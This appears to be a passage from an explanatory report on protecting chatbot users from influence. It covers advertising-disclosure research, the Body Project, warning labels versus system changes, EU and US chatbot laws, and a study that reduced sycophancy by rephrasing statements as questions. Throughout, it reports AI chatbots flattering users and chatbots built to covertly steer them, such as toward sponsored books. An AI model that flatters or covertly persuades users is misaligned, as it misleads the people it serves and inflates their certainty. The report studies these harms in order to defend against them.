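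Adults may find it just as hard to remember, in the middle of an enjoyable conversation, that chatbots tend to flatter.

A disclosure, such as a "PP" logo for product placement on television, is supposed to remind people at the right moment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of 61 papers on product placement, sponsored blogs and similar content. The table gives its correlations as approximate values of *d*.

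| Outcome | Effect of a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | +0.53 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | +0.53 |
| Recognizing the brand later | +0.60 |
| Attitude toward the brand | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favor the brand | −0.05 (could be chance) |

Disclosures helped people recognize advertising much more than they changed opinions of the brand, and they had no detectable effect on what people intended to do. This fits the failure of the "Sponsored" labels in the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Disclosures also made people more likely to recognize the brand later, which regulators may not want.

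Eisend and colleagues then found that people who merely recognized the content as advertising remembered the brand better but liked it no less. People who understood that the content was meant to persuade them liked the brand less. These correlations can't prove causation, but they fit the results for chatbots, where an "AI" label had no effect and a card revealing the chatbot's aim halved the chatbot's effect.

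Disclosures barely helped children recognize advertising (0.04, compared with 0.63 for adults). If anything, children who saw them liked the brand slightly more. Only a few studies tested children, however.

Over the years covered by the meta-analysis, disclosures continued to help people recognize advertising but did less and less to lower their opinion of the brand. People may have got used to sponsored content. If so, a permanent banner about flattery could also lose its effect, because users would know that the chatbot flatters them but no longer mind.

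### Labels on retouched bodies

The thin ideal, the belief that a woman has to be very thin to be attractive, is the closest of these cases to AI drift. In trying to sell copies and clothes, magazines and fashion companies together push women's standards in one direction for years, though few of them set out to make women unhappy with their bodies.

One proposed defense is to label digitally altered photographs. Israel made such labels compulsory in 2012, and France, Australia and the United Kingdom have considered similar measures, according to *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*. The labels are meant to stop women from comparing themselves with a body they know to be unreal.

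Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013) acknowledge in *Reality check* that the early evidence was mixed. They tracked the eye movements of 60 women looking at fashion advertisements and found that the women noticed the labels. Some of the recordings suggested that reading a label that named a particular body part drew the women's eyes to that part. This shows how a label could backfire by drawing attention to the ideal it is supposed to weaken, but the experiment didn't measure how the women felt, so it doesn't show that labels do harm.

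General knowledge about retouching doesn't help people spot it. In an experiment described in *Altered Images*, more than half of the participants failed to notice that a photograph had been altered, and those who believed retouching was common were no better at noticing the change. School media literacy programs have improved body image only slightly, and the improvement hasn't always lasted.

Labels also address the wrong problem. They correct a woman's belief about a photograph, but she can know it is fake and still want to look like it.

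### Arguing against the ideal

The Body Project gets young women who are unhappy with their bodies to argue against the thin ideal themselves, in speech, in writing and through their actions. They might, for example, write a letter about the harms of pursuing the ideal. The program relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behavior conflicts with their attitudes. After participants criticize the ideal in front of others, they become less attached to it, which brings their attitudes back in line with their behavior.

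Biased writing assistants may change people's attitudes in the same way. The Body Project does so deliberately, but its participants know this and use their own words.

The results are much better than any in the research on labels. *Virtual prevention of eating disorders in children, adolescents, and emerging adults* describes a trial that assigned 149 young women with body image concerns to the Body Project, which met by video call for an hour a week over four weeks. Another 148 spent 40 minutes a week writing about their feelings toward their bodies. Over the next two years, 77% fewer women developed an eating disorder in the Body Project group than in the writing group. Since the writing group also focused on their bodies every week, attention and effort alone probably don't explain the difference.

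The longest follow-ups come from D’Adamo, Ghaderi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating whether a peer-led dissonance-based eating disorder prevention program prevents onset*. They combined three randomized trials with 1,092 young women at high risk, in groups led by trained peers. Interviewers who didn't know which group a woman had been in checked for eating disorders over the following two to four years. A review, *Recent Innovations in Eating Disorder Prevention and Early Intervention*, gives these results for follow-ups of up to four years:

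| Disorder | Reduction in the odds of developing it |
|---|---|
| Purging disorder (such as vomiting without binges) | 65% |
| Bulimia nervosa | 53% |
| Anorexia nervosa, including milder forms | 44% (could be chance) |
| Binge eating disorder | 30% (could be chance) |

These figures don't prove that the protection lasted four years. If a program prevented disorders only in its first year, its participants would still have fewer cases in total after four. But the review also reports that improvements in risk factors, such as attachment to the ideal, have lasted up to three years. Inoculation against misinformation, by contrast, usually fades within weeks.

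The program may even change what participants find appealing. In a brain-imaging study, *Dissonance-Based Eating Disorder Prevention Program Reduces Reward Region Response to Thin Models*, the reward regions of participants' brains responded less to pictures of thin models after the program. This is the most interesting result for anyone worried about preference drift, because most of the other defenses only correct beliefs.

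Some programs do less well. *Digital Interventions for Improving Body Dissatisfaction in Children and Emerging Adults* pooled three studies of various online programs and found no significant effect on body satisfaction. After excluding one outlier, it found a small but significant effect (0.29).

Labels and the Body Project differ in too many ways for their results to show that arguing works and labeling doesn't. A label takes a second to read, while the Body Project takes about four hours, happens in a group and recruits women who already suffer from body dissatisfaction. Researchers have also measured different outcomes for the two. The Body Project trials show that the whole program works, but not how much of the benefit comes from arguing against the ideal. Even so, they are good evidence that training can protect people against a pervasive influence that nobody in particular directs.

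### What would have to carry over to AI

The Body Project could give participants something to argue against because the thin ideal has a name and affects many women in the same way. A similar program for chatbot users would need to target a change that many users share and whose direction people can name in advance.

| Possible change in users | Can people name it in advance? | Do many users share it? |
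|---|---|---|
| Preferring a chatbot to friends for personal matters | Yes | Apparently |
| Becoming surer of being right | Yes | Probably, though about different things |
| Picking up a chatbot's favorite words | Only once someone has measured them | Yes |
| Changing one's mind on whatever one happens to discuss | No | No |

A preference for confiding in chatbots is the most promising target. The month-long study by Shi and colleagues suggests that this preference can develop without anyone encouraging it. Participants in a program could write a letter to a younger relative about what is lost when a chatbot settles every quarrel, though they would have to write it without a chatbot's help. They could also role-play persuading a friend to phone someone instead of confiding in a chatbot.

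Flattery is harder to inoculate against because no single belief could serve as the target. It strengthens one user's belief in a business plan and another's grudge against a sister. But both users grow more certain, so a program could target that certainty. Participants might argue against the idea that feeling understood means being right, though we don't know whether that would help them in their next quarrel.

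This approach is of little use against changes that differ from user to user. Researchers can't write an exercise against a shift they haven't identified, and by the time they have measured one, many users may already have changed.

Users would also need to want to resist. The women in the Body Project trials were already unhappy with their bodies, so they had a reason to turn against the ideal. People who confide in a chatbot may be content, and those who volunteer for such a program would probably already have doubts.

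A program like this is also persuasion. The Body Project leads participants to a conclusion that its designers chose in advance, which is easy to defend when the alternative is bulimia. Preferring to confide in a chatbot is much less clearly harmful, especially for someone whose friends are unkind or who has none. If the designers of a program that discouraged this were wrong, they would have talked lonely people out of something that was helping them.

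## Training users or changing the systems

All of these defenses rely on users to take the course, remember the warning or keep the notes. The alternative is to change the AI systems, or the rules their developers follow, so that users have less to defend against.

### Who should do the work

The main argument for training users is that it leaves them free to decide for themselves what to discount. A rule about what chatbots may say requires someone to decide which influences are bad, but teaching people about false dichotomies doesn't require censorship. Users also keep their training when they use products whose makers ignore the rules.

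That last advantage depends on people applying what they learned to new cases, and there is little evidence that they do so when the new case is anything other than a new claim. The argument from freedom is stronger, but it doesn't count against every change to a system. For example, a chatbot that asks a few questions before taking sides in a quarrel arguably leaves more of the thinking to the user than one that flatters her while displaying a warning banner.

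Chater and Loewenstein (2023), two behavioral scientists who had long favored relying on individuals, make the best-known argument against it. *The i-frame and the s-frame* distinguishes policies that help individuals cope with a system (the i-frame) from policies that change the system's rules (the s-frame). They now think their field was wrong to concentrate on individuals, partly because the effects are so small. They cite DellaVigna and Linos's analysis of 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", which try to change behavior by adjusting how people encounter a choice. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals, and selective publication explained about 70% of the gap. Training isn't a nudge, but much of the evidence for it also comes from academics testing their own programs, so its effects will probably be smaller in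 ordinary use.

They worry more that individual-level policies weaken support for systemic ones. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, people who heard about a possible green-energy nudge supported a carbon tax less, apparently because the nudge offered hope of a cheaper solution. In Japan, households randomly assigned to report what they did to save energy also became less supportive of a carbon tax. Chater and Loewenstein argue that corporations have exploited this effect for decades by presenting social problems as failures of individual willpower.

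The evidence for this crowding out is too weak to support the argument. The article also cites a meta-analysis which found that people's own environmental behavior only slightly reduced their support for policy. Governments used both approaches at once against smoking, combining gruesome labels with taxes and bans. Chater and Loewenstein accept that the two can be combined and that systemic policies often fail too.

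The journal published 33 commentaries on the article. One accepts its argument and adds that economists would have to rethink basic concepts such as preferences and incentives. A separate reply, *The I-frame vs. S-frame* (Andreas and Jabakhanji, 2023), blames neoliberalism for leading the behavioral sciences astray, which traces the problem to a cause behind the researchers' own choices.

The closest evidence on AI goes against crowding out. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who learned the chatbot's aim wanted stronger penalties for the campaign than people who saw only the AI label. They judged only that campaign, not regulation in general, but a warning that exposes someone's conduct may well build support for rules. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" might not, because it presents the problem as one for users to manage.

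Chater and Loewenstein also complain that the demand for randomized trials favors individual-level policies, since researchers can rarely change a whole system for only part of the population. Chatbots are a partial exception because a developer can give a random half of its users a less flattering model and compare the two halves. Nobody therefore has to choose user training just because it is easier to test.

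### Does a warning make people feel safe?

An ineffective warning could be worse than none if it makes people careless. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this possibility because their warning banners lowered trust in a flattering chatbot without clearly reducing its influence. They did not measure whether anyone felt protected, however. People who feel falsely safe should be more willing to use the chatbot, but those who saw the banners were slightly less inclined to return to it.

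Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that labels may leave people thinking they understand how the system works, which could make them rely on it more. They cite two studies for this, but one of them, by Puppart and Aru, is evidence against it, because the longer lesson made students more doubtful of ChatGPT.

So the charge is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by asking warned and unwarned people how much a chatbot had influenced them, then comparing their answers with its actual influence on each group. The charge would be right if the warned group underestimated the chatbot's influence by more than the unwarned group did.

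The idea that warnings reassure legislators is easier to believe. One of the carbon-tax experiments included policymakers, and the prospect of a nudge reduced support for the tax in that experiment too. A government that has made labels compulsory can point to them when people ask what it has done about AI flattery. The same research suggests a simple remedy, which is to publish a warning label's measured effect when proposing it. Support for the tax rose when people learned how little the nudge would achieve.

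### How many conversations a defense reaches

Even a good warning does nothing in conversations it doesn't reach. If it halves persuasion but reaches only 40% of conversations, and the rest are equally persuasive, total persuasion falls by 20%:

total reduction = share of conversations reached × reduction in those conversations = 40% × 50% = 20%

The table varies the assumptions. The figures are invented except for the 12%, which is roughly the share of users who watched enough of the Instagram prebunking advertisement to count as viewers. That row optimistically assumes that the advertisement halves a chatbot's influence, which nobody has shown.

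| Defense | Conversations reached | Reduction where it reaches | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Warning, if the conversations it misses are twice as persuasive | 40% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Video advertisement | 12% | 50% | 6% |
| Change to the AI system | 100% | 20% | 20% |

If a warning removes half of the influence in 40% of conversations, a change to the system that works in every conversation has to remove only a fifth of the influence to match it.

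Reach should be measured as the share of conversations in which people receive the warning, whether or not they remember it, because the halving in the British experiment is an average that already includes people who forgot the card. The experiment may also have understated the effect of disclosure. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that in a real campaign people could ignore the chatbot or leave sooner. Some might do so as soon as they read the card.

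A label in the chat window reaches nearly every user, but training that people have to seek out or come back for reaches far fewer, as the dropouts from the booster experiments suggest.

Training is also likely to miss contented heavy users, who have a disproportionate share of conversations. If a tenth of users account for half of all conversations and none of them take the course, training everyone else would reach only the other half.

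### What the law tells users

A law can make a warning reach almost everyone. But the disclosure rules now in force mostly require companies to tell users that a chatbot is AI, and telling them this had no measurable effect on political persuasion or flattery.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. The duty doesn't apply where this is obvious, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, and in a chat window it usually is. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. They are not binding, but companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the *EU AI Act Update* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The notice has to appear by the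 first interaction, and calling the chatbot an "assistant" or burying the notice in the terms and conditions is not enough.

The guidelines come closest to addressing intent in their rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent must disclose whose behalf it is acting on and repeat this at key steps, such as when it asks for authorization. This helps users guess what the agent might be trying to get from them, but it doesn't reveal the agent's instructions.

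European rules on political advertising already require more disclosure than a label stating that something is AI. Regulation 2024/900 makes advertisers identify political advertisements, name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, explain the main reasons why someone is seeing the advertisement. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think it is a better model for them than an AI label.

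The AI Act also has a provision on AI literacy, Article 4, which the EU weakened in 2026. Companies that provide or use AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff were AI literate, but now they only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. They need not "guarantee any specific level" of it, according to the amended article as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The change took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason for it, given in the preamble to the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones.

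Even the stricter version would not have helped most chatbot users, because it covered staff and not customers. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of AI's risks and possible harms, so an employer could teach people about sycophancy, but Article 4 does not specifically require this.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions, chatbots that simulate a relationship with the user, to tell users they are not communicating with a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). Operators must give this notice at the start of a conversation, though they need not give the opening notice more than once a day. If the conversation continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

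California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. When an operator knows a user is a minor, the law requires the operator to disclose that the chatbot is AI, and to remind the user periodically of this and to take a break, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). A reminder to take a break might help simply by ending a long conversation, even if the user doesn't recognize that they are being influenced. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that private individuals can sue under the California law, while in New York only the attorney general can seek penalties.

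Both states have since gone beyond disclosure. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, quotes Newsom saying that parents "can’t compete with the engineering". OpenAI supported the bill, so AI companies do not always resist systemic rules, though a company may support a rule to avoid a stricter one. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that New York legislation signed that month also requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits.

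From January 1, 2027, a New York law signed on October 28 will bar companies from offering any of 12 kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. The features listed in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) include flattery or sycophancy, outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, and attempts to increase engagement that override its safety measures. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this bill among proposals for warning labels, but the signed version bans the behavior instead.

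| Rule | Who benefits | What users learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | People dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obviously AI | Identity; for agents, also whom they act for |
| EU, Article 4 | Staff of companies that provide or use AI | Possibly tendencies, if the employer covers them |
| New York, 2025 rule | Users of AI companions | Identity |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Identity |
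| California, SB 1119 | Minors | Nothing about influence, but it limits their time |
| New York, 2026 law | Minors and users of unchecked age | Nothing, but it bans flattery |

None of these rules requires a company to tell people that it has instructed a chatbot to change their minds, or to warn them that the chatbot tends to agree with them. The New York ban protects teenagers even if they never notice flattery, but it has drawbacks that warnings don't. Companies have to check ages before they can offer the banned features to adults, and a ban on personal opinions is the kind of speech rule that defenders of training want to avoid. It is unsettled whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, although Bot Mutiny reads the law's definition as broad.

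### Fixes that users need not notice

Developers can reduce sycophancy without waiting for a law. *Ask don't tell*, a study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared how models respond to questions and to statements that varied in how certain they sounded, whose perspective they took, and whether they affirmed or denied something. The models were substantially more sycophantic in response to statements. Sycophancy increased with the certainty the user expressed and was worse when the message was in the first person.

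The researchers then asked the model to turn each statement into a question before answering. If a user wrote "I'm convinced my sister overreacted", for example, the model might answer the question "Did my sister overreact?" This significantly reduced sycophancy and worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

Users can rephrase their own messages this way, but they have to remember to do it. People who feel certain are the least likely to think of it, and they get the most flattery. If the developer builds the step into the product, it also works for people who have never heard of sycophancy.

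These experiments measured the models' replies rather than users' beliefs. The number puzzle in Batista and Griffiths's study provides some evidence on beliefs, because random sequences helped people find the rule without requiring them to recognize any bias. But neither study tested both whether rewording a message makes the reply less flattering and whether that reply then improves the user's judgment.

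Ibrahim and colleagues suggest building chatbots that present several perspectives, or that interview users about a conflict instead of immediately validating them. They didn't test either idea. Both are attractive because they could bring in the other person's side of the story, which a warning banner can't supply.

Changing the system is a better defense against drift than against steering. A company whose chatbot makes a user surer that her sister overreacted would lose only some of her approval by removing that influence. A bookseller that built a chatbot to promote sponsored titles probably won't remove that influence unless a law forces it to. Changing the system also gives developers more power, because they have to decide what counts as a fair answer for millions of people.

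To enforce New York's ban, the attorney general will need a way to tell flattery from ordinary encouragement. The work of Dubois and colleagues suggests that investigators could give a chatbot the same claim as a confident statement and as a neutral question, then measure how much more favorable its answer to the statement was. They could repeat this test thousands of times without having to ask teenagers whether the chatbot had flattered them.
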